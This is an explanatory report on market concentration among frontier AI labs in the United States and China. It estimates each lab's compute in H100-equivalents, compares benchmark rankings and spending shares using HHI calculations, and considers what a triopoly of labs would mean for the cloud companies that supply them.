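# Whether three frontier AI labs could come to dominate in the United States and China, and what that would mean for cloud computing

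## Frontier labs, cloud companies and what a triopoly would be

Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. There are only a few, nearly all of them in the United States or China. Some of the best known own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies, which fill data centres with computers and sell the use of them over the internet. If three labs came to dominate the market, economists would call it a triopoly. That would matter to cloud companies because the labs are some of their largest customers and, in certain cases, their direct competitors.

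### What a frontier lab does with its computers

A frontier lab is a developer whose best model matches the most capable model available or comes within a stated distance of it. The number of frontier labs depends on the distance chosen. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai had a model whose cybersecurity skills were six to seven months behind the leaders', according to *Leading AI companies*, a page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Z.ai would count as a frontier lab on that skill if the definition allowed a lag of nine months, but not if it allowed only three.

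Compute is the computing capacity of AI chips, and labs use it for research, training and inference. Training produces a model. Chips process a vast collection of text, code and images and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts that material well. Further rounds of training enable the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Inference is running the finished model for its users. An AI agent that works on a piece of software for hours uses far more compute than a chatbot answering a question.

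Research takes more compute than outsiders tend to assume. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list its uses: running experiments at various sizes, generating artificial training data, testing ideas that may not work, and training whole models that the company never releases. They estimate that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final runs behind its released models. Final runs took 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, another Chinese developer, based on totals from the companies' stock-market filings. The final runs' share of calculations performed is probably higher than their share of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

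This split matters for regulation. A compute threshold is the number of training operations above which a legal duty applies to a model or developer. People who discuss these thresholds usually think of the final training run, and so leave out most of what a lab spends on development.

If most of the expense of developing a model lies in finding out what works, a rival that learns this from the leader can avoid much of that expense. Matching a leading model some months later at much lower cost is called fast following. Denain and Wu looked for evidence of it, reasoning that a follower should need fewer experiments and so use a larger share of its compute for final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to settle the question.

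Inference is the other large cost. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between inference and development. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, devoted a somewhat larger share to development that year, spending about $4.1 billion on research and training and $2.7 billion on inference, according to figures Epoch AI drew from press reports. The cost of training a model is the same however many customers use it, while the cost of inference rises with use.

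Labs run many kinds of chip, so comparing them takes a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e), equal to the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) sets out the conversion:

H100e = number of chips × (peak speed of one such chip ÷ peak speed of one H100)

Speed here means 8-bit operations per second. This low-precision arithmetic is fast and suits AI models. Google's TPUv7 chip is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. OpenAI had access to roughly 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025.

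The H100e measures peak speed, which chips rarely reach. Denain and Wu assumed that the main training runs at MiniMax and Z.ai reached between 15% and 35% of peak speed. They also assumed that both companies used the H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower links to other chips. An H800 therefore counts as one H100e, even though it gets less done than an H100.

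### The chain from chip to application

*Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, divides the industry into five layers: computing hardware, infrastructure (data centres and cloud services), data, models and applications. Labs gather data from public and private collections, while the other four layers form a chain of buyers and sellers.

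Nvidia is the best-known maker of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* lists Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei as the major vendors. Most of these firms design their chips and leave the manufacturing to specialists such as TSMC in Taiwan.

Cloud companies buy chips or design their own, install them in data centres with enough power and cooling, and rent them out. The largest are called hyperscalers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. According to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), three companies hold roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud capacity. Oracle, long a database company, also rents computing capacity to AI labs. CoreWeave is a neocloud, a newer company that mainly rents out AI chips. Customers can pay by the hour or commit for years. For hourly rental, Denain and Wu used a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip.

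OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from cloud companies. OpenAI uses Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and has added Google and Amazon. Anthropic's main suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing that compute is the company's largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 against revenue of $11.6 billion. To depend less on its three main suppliers, Anthropic began around the end of September 2026 to sign leases for data centres that outside partners will manage for it.

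Meta and SpaceX own much of the computing capacity their AI labs use. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Meta Superintelligence Labs shares Meta's chips with Instagram's recommendation systems, and Meta rents extra capacity from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. SpaceXAI, which grew out of Elon Musk's company xAI, relies mostly on two data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. In 2026 SpaceX also began renting capacity to Anthropic and Google, both of which compete with its own lab.

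Google is both a lab and a cloud company. Google DeepMind develops the Gemini models, Google designs the TPU chips, and Google Cloud rents TPUs to outside customers, including Anthropic. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to the cloud division, and Epoch AI notes that this half includes Gemini running for business customers. Google's total capacity is therefore a poor guide to DeepMind's. Google also faces an awkward choice between renting chips to Anthropic and keeping them for DeepMind.

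Google has also invested in Anthropic and buys its models. Like Google, Amazon and Microsoft are each Anthropic's supplier, investor, customer and competitor. Forlini reported that Anthropic told prospective investors these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn about its business from the capacity it orders. Economists call it foreclosure when a supplier uses its control over an input, such as compute, to shut out or weaken rivals.

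China has both broad firms and specialists. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, are active in most or all of the layers that Frost and colleagues describe. Alibaba, for example, sells cloud services, develops the Qwen models and designs an inference chip. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot are more like OpenAI and Anthropic. Filings by Z.ai and MiniMax suggest that both rent most of their research compute.

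DeepSeek, Z.ai and other labs release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Any cloud company with suitable chips can therefore sell inference on these models, and the lab that paid to train a model may earn nothing from the sale.

The last group, application developers, builds products such as coding assistants or customer-service agents on top of a lab's model. Developers reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another. Some buy this access from the lab and others from a cloud company. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centres, and OpenAI takes a share of the revenue. Changing supplier can be expensive. When OpenAI altered the access points for an older model, GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications faced costly migrations, according to Brookings. Labs also sell finished applications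 such as ChatGPT, so a developer may compete with the company whose model it uses.

### What counts as a triopoly

A monopoly is a market with a single seller, and a duopoly has two. A triopoly is a market in which three sellers hold most of the sales and each affects the price; smaller sellers may survive around them. Duopolies and triopolies are both oligopolies, the general name in OECD's *Oligopoly markets* for markets that a small number of suppliers dominate. (The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on economic policy.)

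An oligopoly differs from a crowded market because its firms are interdependent, which Macmillan's economics textbook describes as each firm's profit depending noticeably on what the others do. Together, the firms would earn the most by restricting output as a monopolist would. But any one of them can gain by selling more than its share under such an arrangement, and this temptation is the main protection for buyers.

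Unlike a count of sellers, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) accounts for their size. It is the sum of the squares of the sellers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and an evenly split duopoly scores 5,000. Three equal sellers score about 3,330, but three sellers with 60%, 30% and 10% of the market score 3,600 + 900 + 100 = 4,600, which is close to the score of an evenly split duopoly.

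A high concentration score also does not prove that buyers are doing badly. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief, calls model development highly oligopolistic but reports that the quality-adjusted price of language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. During that period, the model with the best performance for its price usually kept that position for only a few months.

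### Which three, and in which market

A triopoly of AI labs could take several forms. In an American triopoly, three American labs lead the world, and Chinese labs trail far enough in quality or sales that the leaders can set prices without much regard to them. In a mixed triopoly, three labs lead worldwide and at least one of them is Chinese. That would require a Chinese lab to win customers well beyond China, which is harder than building a good model.

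The remaining possibility is that each country would have its own oligopoly of a few labs. Law, security policy or lack of access would keep most buyers in each country with domestic labs. Neither group would need to have exactly three labs.

Worldwide figures can badly understate concentration if the United States and China are separate markets. Suppose the two markets were equal in size, with three equal labs in each and no sales between them. The worldwide HHI, calculated across six equal sellers, would be about 1,670, half the HHI within either country.

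The market has to be defined before its dominant labs can be counted. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. With a gap that wide, a world ranking by sales could show an American triopoly even if no company in China bought an American model. Sales figures also leave out much of the use of open-weight models, which people can run without paying the lab that made them.

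An American triopoly would send most of the world's demand for frontier AI compute to the cloud companies that supply American labs. Under two national oligopolies, Alibaba and Tencent would keep a large home market for their own clouds and models.

### Why the number matters

Price is the best-studied reason the number of sellers in a market matters. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) pooled results from earlier laboratory markets and reported two new experiments with 368 participants. Tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices up without agreeing to, weakened from two firms to three and again from three to four. This suggests buyers would do worse with three labs than with four, although experimental markets are very different from an industry whose products go out of date within months. Three labs with most of the industry's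 revenue could also reserve chips years in advance, leaving newcomers only the remainder. If one of the three were Google DeepMind, a newcomer might have to rent compute from its rival's parent. A regulator could inspect three companies more thoroughly than ten, but a fault in one widely used model would affect more of the economy. The OECD also warns that dominant firms active in several layers of the chain could use undue influence to shape the rules that apply to them.

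## Defining the market and counting the leading labs

Competition authorities define a market as a group of products that buyers treat as substitutes. To test a proposed market, they usually imagine that one company controls every product in it. If raising prices by about 5% would be unprofitable for that company because too many customers would leave, the proposed market is too narrow, and the authorities add whatever those customers would buy instead.

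This test is hard to apply to AI models because customers' needs differ so much. A firm that sorts invoices can probably choose among a dozen models, while a firm that wants an agent to rebuild its payment software may accept only the best two. Some large buyers' IT departments were avoiding long commitments to any one model so that they could switch, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (April 2026). That suggests a fairly wide market, but a proper test needs data on how customers respond to prices, which labs don't publish. Most analysts instead count labs directly, by distance from the best model, presence on the price-performance frontier, share of spending or share of use. These four methods give different counts.

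### Distance from the best model

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, combines about ten tests into one score, the Intelligence Index. Its *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) gives each leading lab's best score on 17 July 2026: Anthropic 60, OpenAI 59, Moonshot 57, SpaceXAI 54, and Meta and Z.ai 51 each. Two labs are leaders if the definition includes only those within one point of the top score. There are three within three points, four within six points, and six within nine points. Artificial Analysis set its cutoff at 50 and so counted six. Google had no model above the cutoff.

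It is hard to say what any of these gaps is worth commercially. The LMSYS leaderboard, which Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, used to compare labs, makes this a little easier. Its users see two models' answers to the same request and pick the better one, and a formula from chess turns their choices into ratings. If model A's rating is Δ points above model B's, then

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

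In November 2024 OpenAI's top model led Google's by 37 points, so users would prefer its answer about 55% of the time. It led fourth-placed Anthropic's by 54 points, so users would prefer its answer over Anthropic's about 58% of the time. Korinek and Vipra concluded that the leading models were close substitutes. That is reasonable for everyday questions but less convincing for tasks that take an agent hours, which one model may finish and another may not.

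### The price-performance frontier

A lab can put pressure on its rivals without having the best model if it offers good value. The OECD plots models by quality and price, and its frontier consists of the cheapest model at each level of quality. Over three years, the number of developers on this frontier rose from two to eight, including large technology companies and specialised newcomers. The number of companies developing language models also grew from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026.

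Eight is a generous count of leading labs, since a mediocre model can reach the frontier if no equally good model costs less. The OECD also compares prices per token, the fragment of text that labs charge for, but models use very different numbers of tokens for the same job. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used about 27,000 output tokens per task and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 used about 78,000, for the same overall score. Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable cost $7.63.

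Fewer labs are on the frontier when it is measured by cost per task. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.2* (2026) listed four on 4 September: Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z.ai. By 17 November only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta remained, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The difference between the OECD's eight labs and these three comes at least partly from the method, so it doesn't show that five competitors dropped out. These three are also not the leaders in capability. On 17 November Google had the third-ranked model but was not on the cost frontier, while Meta was on it without a model in the top three.

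### Share of spending

Because a triopoly is a matter of sales, share of spending is the most direct measure of one. It is also the hardest to obtain. The most cited figures come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, estimated that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Meta, Canada's Cohere, France's Mistral and many smaller developers shared the other 12%. The three large shares give

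HHI = 40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770

The other 12% would add 144 if a single company held all of it, and almost nothing if dozens of companies shared it. The full HHI is therefore between 2,770 and 2,914. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. That number is about 3.6 at the bottom of the range and 3.4 at the top.

The 2023 US merger guidelines, which the Federal Trade Commission's new leadership kept in force in February 2025, call a market highly concentrated when its HHI exceeds 1,800. The HHI for business spending on language models was far above that. This is legal, but the authorities presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the HHI by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800. A merger raises the HHI by twice the product of the two firms' shares. On Menlo's figures, Google has 21% of the market, so it could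 trigger the presumption by buying a lab with only 3% (2 × 21 × 3 = 126).

Menlo Ventures has a financial interest in these numbers. It has invested in Anthropic over several funding rounds, as TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025) pointed out. Its method also leaves room for error, because the "spending" shares are reported usage converted into dollars. Menlo asked about 500 decision-makers at US companies what share of their AI work ran on each model, weighted the answers by the size of each business, and checked the results against published financial figures.

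Menlo's earlier figures show how much the shares can move. At the end of 2023, OpenAI had 50%, Anthropic 12% and Google 7%, for an HHI of at least 2,693. Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) put Anthropic at 32%, OpenAI at 25%, Google at 20% and Meta at 9% by the middle of 2025, for an HHI of 2,130, equivalent to about 4.7 equal-sized firms. Concentration fell as OpenAI lost its lead, then rose within six months as Anthropic extended its own. Some of the rise may be noise, because the mid-2025 survey had only 150 respondents.

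Google's share has probably fallen since late 2025. Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $46 billion a year. *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Google's Gemini business was running at $12 billion a year in the same quarter. On these figures Anthropic's revenue was nearly four times Gemini's, whereas its share in Menlo's late-2025 figures was about twice Google's. This is only a rough check, because the two revenue totals may not cover the same kinds of product.

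### Share of use

Langfuse sells software that records how its customers' applications use AI models. Its *State of LLMs September 2025* (2025), based on more than 20,000 organisations, gives OpenAI 55.3% of use, Google 13.1% and Anthropic 7.3%. Less popular models make up the remaining 24.3%. The HHI for the three labs is 3,283, close to that of a market split equally among three firms, even though OpenAI alone has more than half the use. Showing that the market is a triopoly therefore requires the individual shares as well as the index.

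The same three labs lead by spending and by use, but Anthropic ranks first among them by spending and last by use. Price may be part of the reason, since an expensive model that customers reserve for hard work can earn a lot from few requests. Langfuse's customers may also be atypical. They are building their own applications, whereas much of Anthropic's business is in coding, where Tully and colleagues estimate its share at 54%.

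### How the count has changed since 2023

In September 2023 Korinek and Vipra described a market with one clear leader, OpenAI, whose GPT-4 was well ahead of all other models. By November 2024 they counted 16 labs with models better than the original GPT-4, a fixed standard that the leaders had long since passed. By the LMSYS formula, OpenAI's newest model would have beaten the original GPT-4 in about 71% of comparisons. OpenAI also still had a large lead in users and revenue.

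By the end of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were the clear "big 3", according to Kan and Brookhart's article. In January 2026 the three were within two points of one another on the Intelligence Index, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. In February Google took a four-point lead, as The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported. The table shows the top three labs from then to November, with scores where Artificial Analysis' announcements allow. Its October ranking comes from Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026). The tests changed several times during the year, so scores are comparable only within a row or between the last two rows.

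| Date in 2026 | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | OpenAI (50) | Anthropic (49) | Google (48) |
| February | Google (57) | Anthropic (53) | OpenAI (51) |
| 17 July | Anthropic (60) | OpenAI (59) | Moonshot (57) |
| 4 September | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
| 27 October | Anthropic (58) | OpenAI (57) | Google (50) |
| 17 November | Anthropic | OpenAI (62) | Google (60) |

Anthropic and OpenAI have been first and second at every date since July. Third place went from Moonshot to Meta to Google in about three months. The evidence on capability is therefore much stronger for two leading labs than for any particular three.

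In a SemiAnalysis report published on 9 July, *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) called the frontier a "two horse race" between OpenAI and Anthropic. They thought the Chinese labs had too little compute to reach it and that Meta had the best chance of catching up. Later that month a Taiwanese news report, 台灣產經新聞網's *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五* (2026), attributed the word "duopoly" to SemiAnalysis and said the firm ranked Google fifth. One reason it gave for the duopoly was that OpenAI and Anthropic were adding roughly equal amounts of annual revenue each month.

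*The Warring States Period*, an essay for investors about the same month, argued instead that new models from SpaceXAI and Meta had turned a perceived duopoly into a fluid oligopoly. It counted five credible American labs and ten labs of sufficient scale worldwide, four of them Chinese and one French. The five American labs are also the companies whose computing power Epoch AI tracks as the largest frontier developers, according to its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

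The two camps disagreed more about what makes a lab a contender than about the facts. SemiAnalysis gave most weight to revenue and to how well models do real work. The essay gave most weight to money, because Google, Meta and SpaceX have other businesses that can pay for repeated attempts to reach the frontier, though it acknowledged that OpenAI and Anthropic still dominated in funding and revenue. SemiAnalysis' criteria are better for a regulator assessing prices today, while the essay's is more useful for judging who might enter if the leaders raised their prices.

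SemiAnalysis went further in August, when Kan and Brookhart declared that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab. They placed Gemini eighth or ninth, put the chance of a recovery at essentially zero and didn't expect the forthcoming Gemini 4 to change that. Little more than three months later, a Gemini 4 model was third on the Intelligence Index, two points behind OpenAI's best. SemiAnalysis's *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) called the next Gemini 4 model an impressive improvement but overrated. Even so, a regulator who had removed Google from a list of leading labs in August would have had to restore it by November.

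### Where counts go wrong

Relying on one benchmark to count the leading labs can mislead, because rankings differ between benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index on 17 November, but GPT-6.2 Astra came first nine days later on GDPx, SemiAnalysis' own benchmark. GDPx consists of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and cybersecurity, where SemiAnalysis expects the best models to be most valuable. Results can also differ by subject within one index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. The number of leading labs stays the same when those at the top trade places, but the choice of benchmark can change it when labs are within a point or two of the cutoff.

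A benchmark can also change while keeping its name. On 4 September Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra behind Claude Fable 5.1, but on 9 September it scored both at 53, probably because the tests had changed. The later results include a business-workflow test and a newer coding test that were not in the list of changes five days earlier. The scale had shifted even more since July, with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, falling from 59 to 47 by 9 September. A rule such as "every lab above 50" therefore has to specify both the version of the index and the date.

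The date of measurement alone can determine whether a company counts. Google was first in February, seventh on 4 September and third in November. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring a lab to stay within the chosen distance for, say, three quarters out of four, but a fast-rising lab would then go uncounted for most of a year.

Leading labs are also harder to count when the best model isn't on sale. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 as the leader on the most heavily weighted test in its index and noted that the model was unavailable at the time. A model nobody can buy puts no direct pressure on prices, so it shouldn't count towards a lab's position in the market. The lab can still use the model internally, so it should count in an assessment of safety risks, which needs a separate list.

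Mixing markets can distort the count of leading labs. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (March 2026) described an oligopoly of three and cited Menlo's data to say that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google controlled almost 90% of a $37 billion business market. Menlo's $37 billion covers all business spending on generative AI, including applications and infrastructure. The three labs' 88% share is of business spending on language model APIs, which Menlo put at $12.5 billion.

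Menlo's mid-2025 figures covered larger US companies and successful start-ups but left out consumer products, as heise online's *Changing of the guard* noted. OpenAI earns much of its money from ChatGPT subscribers, so 27% probably understates its share of all sales. A narrower market can also be more concentrated than the whole. For coding alone, Menlo's shares of 54% for Anthropic and 21% for OpenAI give an HHI of at least 3,357, equivalent to at most three equal firms. A company that buys AI mainly to write software therefore has fewer real choices than the figures for all business spending suggest.

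## Measuring who uses the computing power and who owns it

Sales and benchmark scores show which labs lead today, while compute shows which have the means to keep developing and running models at that scale. Counting compute by user gives a very different picture from counting it by owner. OpenAI probably used more compute than any other lab at the end of 2025 but owned almost none of it. Google owned more than any other company, but Google DeepMind probably had access to less than half of Google's chips. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and held $321.4 billion of signed leases that had not yet started, as Global Data Center Hub reported in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

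Knowing how much computing power each lab uses helps in judging which labs can compete at the frontier, and ownership data helps identify who could cut a lab off or charge it more.

### From gigawatts to chips

Labs rarely disclose which chips they use, so Epoch AI estimates their computing power from electricity, spending and the size of known data centres. OpenAI's is the easiest to estimate because it has disclosed its power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025.

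The first step in the conversion is to establish whether OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts is IT power, the electricity that reaches the computing equipment, or the whole facility's power, which includes cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI puts the chance that OpenAI meant IT power at 90%. If OpenAI meant the whole facility, its IT power was lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. After allowing for this, for rounding and for possible errors in OpenAI's total, the central estimate of IT power is 1.95 gigawatts.

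The next step is to estimate how much power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by servers and network equipment. An H100 needs about 1,453 watts, so one megawatt runs 688 of them. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts but is 2.53 times as fast. One megawatt runs 478 GB200s, which equal about 1,210 H100e. OpenAI's 1,950 megawatts would come to 1.34 million H100e if every chip were an H100, and 2.36 million if every chip were a GB200.

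The mix of chips clearly matters, and Epoch AI has to infer it. It assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia was selling, with a delay of half a quarter to two quarters between sale and use. For the end of 2025 this gives about 1.48 chips of the Hopper generation, to which the H100 belongs, for every Blackwell chip. Together those 2.48 chips provide 1.48 + 2.53 = 4.01 H100e and need about 4,240 watts, so

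4.01 H100e ÷ 4,240 watts ≈ 945 H100e per megawatt

Multiplying by 1,950 megawatts gives 1.84 million H100e. The full calculation, which also includes older, less efficient A100 chips, gives a central result of 1.74 million.

Epoch AI runs the calculation many times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random from plausible ranges. The median is the middle result, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th. OpenAI's interval is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e.

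Gigawatts alone would understate how fast OpenAI's computing power has grown. Its power capacity grew nine- to tenfold in two years, but its compute grew about 17-fold because newer chips perform more operations per watt.

### Checking the result against spending

Spending offers a second route to the same number:

H100e = yearly rate of spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025. Because its spending rose throughout the year, Epoch AI estimated its December rate and divided that by rental prices at the time. The result was 1.64 million H100e, 6% below the estimate based on power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimates were 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power. The close match for 2025 may be partly luck, though the uncertainty intervals overlap in both years.

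The estimate for Anthropic rests on weaker evidence. It starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Because OpenAI had an interest in how its rival compared, Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It also assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 chips made up about half of that capacity. Trainium2 provides roughly 750 H100e per megawatt, against about 980 for the Nvidia and Google chips that made up the rest. The blended figure of 865 gives Anthropic 1.19 million H100e. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%, so the estimate depends much more on the memo's power figure than on the chip mix.

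Anthropic's spending does not fit the memo very well. In 2025 it spent about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute, yet the memo puts its power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's own chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's. Data centres provide a better check on the memo than spending does. Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana, part of Project Rainier, had about 470,000 H100e of Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. A second Amazon site in Mississippi, which Anthropic probably also used, had about 200,000. Anthropic also rented a lot of Nvidia and Google hardware elsewhere, so a total above a million H100e is believable.

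SpaceXAI's computing power is simpler to estimate. Epoch AI relies largely on the company's statements to count the chips in its two Memphis data centres, then adds a small allowance for other sites and rented capacity.

### Dividing up Google's and Meta's fleets

Google's and Meta's chips are easier to estimate than their labs' shares of them. Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that about 69% of this capacity was running, because chips take weeks or months to install, which leaves 3.42 million H100e. Google Cloud used about half of that, and Epoch AI guesses that work related to DeepMind took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half. DeepMind's share of the whole is then

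0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

or about 1.58 million H100e. Shares anywhere from 32% to 67% are plausible.

Two outside figures suggest that DeepMind uses a large share of Google's compute. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a budget line that consists mostly of shared AI research and development. OpenAI's entire research and development budget was $19 billion, and Google gets more compute for its money because it designs its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. SemiAnalysis estimated that training at DeepMind took about 40% of all Google's compute, but that looks too high, because if half of the compute went to the cloud division, only a tenth would be left for advertising, search and the consumer version of Gemini.

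Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, of which about 1.7 million was running. Epoch AI estimates that Meta Superintelligence Labs used about half of the running capacity, with a range from a third to four-fifths, plus about 90,000 rented H100e. The rest ran Meta's recommendation systems. Early in 2025 Meta said that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business rather than generative AI. It then hired heavily for the new lab, so the balance may have shifted toward generative AI by December.

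### The five largest users

Epoch AI published these estimates for December 2025 in September 2026. The last column gives each lab's share of the combined 6.13 million H100e.

| Lab | Median (million H100e) | 90% interval (million H100e) | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% |
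| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% |

The top three labs hold about 74% of the total. That share is more certain than the ranking. DeepMind's estimate has the widest interval, but moving it from one end of that interval to the other, with the other labs at their medians, changes the top three's share only from 71% to 77%. But DeepMind could easily have been ahead of OpenAI, and Meta could have been ahead of Anthropic.

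Summing the squared shares gives an HHI of about 2,220. Five equal firms would score 2,000, the minimum for a group of five, so these labs are fairly similar in size, equivalent to about 4.5 equal ones. The score is above the US authorities' threshold of 1,800, as it would be for any five firms. That threshold was also meant for sellers competing for customers, and most of these labs buy compute.

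A lab's rank by compute is a poor guide to its rank by capability. Anthropic has led the Intelligence Index since July 2026, after ending 2025 with about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute. DeepMind had more compute than Anthropic but still fell out of the top six in the summer.

### Why 74% can also be 28%

The same three labs' share is much smaller when measured against all the AI compute in the world. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If chips take one quarter to install, about 16 million H100e was running by then, and the three labs' 4.52 million was 28% of it. If installation takes two quarters, about 12 million was running and their share was 38%.

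The 38% estimate is probably a little high. A longer delay would also reduce the number of Google's chips in operation, and therefore DeepMind's compute. If only 55% of Google's fleet (the low end of Epoch AI's range) was running, DeepMind would have had about 1.26 million H100e, and the three labs would have had about 35% of the world total.

Both statements are true because the 74% is a share of five American labs' compute, while the 28% is a share of the compute of all users of AI chips. The 74% is useful for judging whether any leading lab can greatly outspend its closest rivals, and whether Meta or SpaceXAI has enough compute to challenge the top three. The 28% is better for judging whether three labs have already taken so much of the supply that a newcomer couldn't find any. They had not at the end of 2025, although their share was growing.

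The other 72% ran recommendation systems, image and video generators, smaller labs' models, open-weight models and research in fields such as biology and robotics. A new lab would have to outbid those users or wait for new chips. Still, three labs using a quarter to a third of the compute is very different from three labs using three-quarters of it.

### Who owns the chips

A count by owner attributes most of the computing power the labs use to the cloud companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists rented chips under the company that provides them, so the Indiana campus is counted under Amazon, whereas the count by user puts it under Anthropic. Adding a lab's share of use to its supplier's share of ownership would count the same chips twice.

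Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its own TPUs made up almost 4 million of its 5 million H100 equivalents. Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute. By adding up each quarter's holdings, Epoch AI found that Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. These shares are based on chips sold, some of which had not yet been installed.

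Five companies own about 71% of the computing power, but none of them comes close to controlling the supply. Google's 25% share adds 625 to the HHI, and Meta's 10% adds 100. The other three companies together hold about 36%, which adds at least 432. The HHI is therefore at least 1,157, and it would be higher if one of those three were much larger than the others. Google stands out because, on the median figures, about 1.84 million H100e of its running compute served purposes other than DeepMind's, which is more than OpenAI had in total. Google could give DeepMind much more compute without buying more chips, if it was willing to take the capacity from its advertising business or its cloud customers.

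### Research against inference

Labs with similar amounts of compute can divide it very differently between research and inference. OpenAI's even split in 2025 implies about 870,000 H100e for research and training and the same for inference. Anthropic devoted about 60% of its compute spending to research and training, which implies about 720,000 H100e if a unit of compute cost the same for both uses. Anthropic therefore had more than four-fifths of OpenAI's research and training compute but little more than half of its inference compute. This may help explain how Anthropic kept up with OpenAI in model capability despite having less compute.

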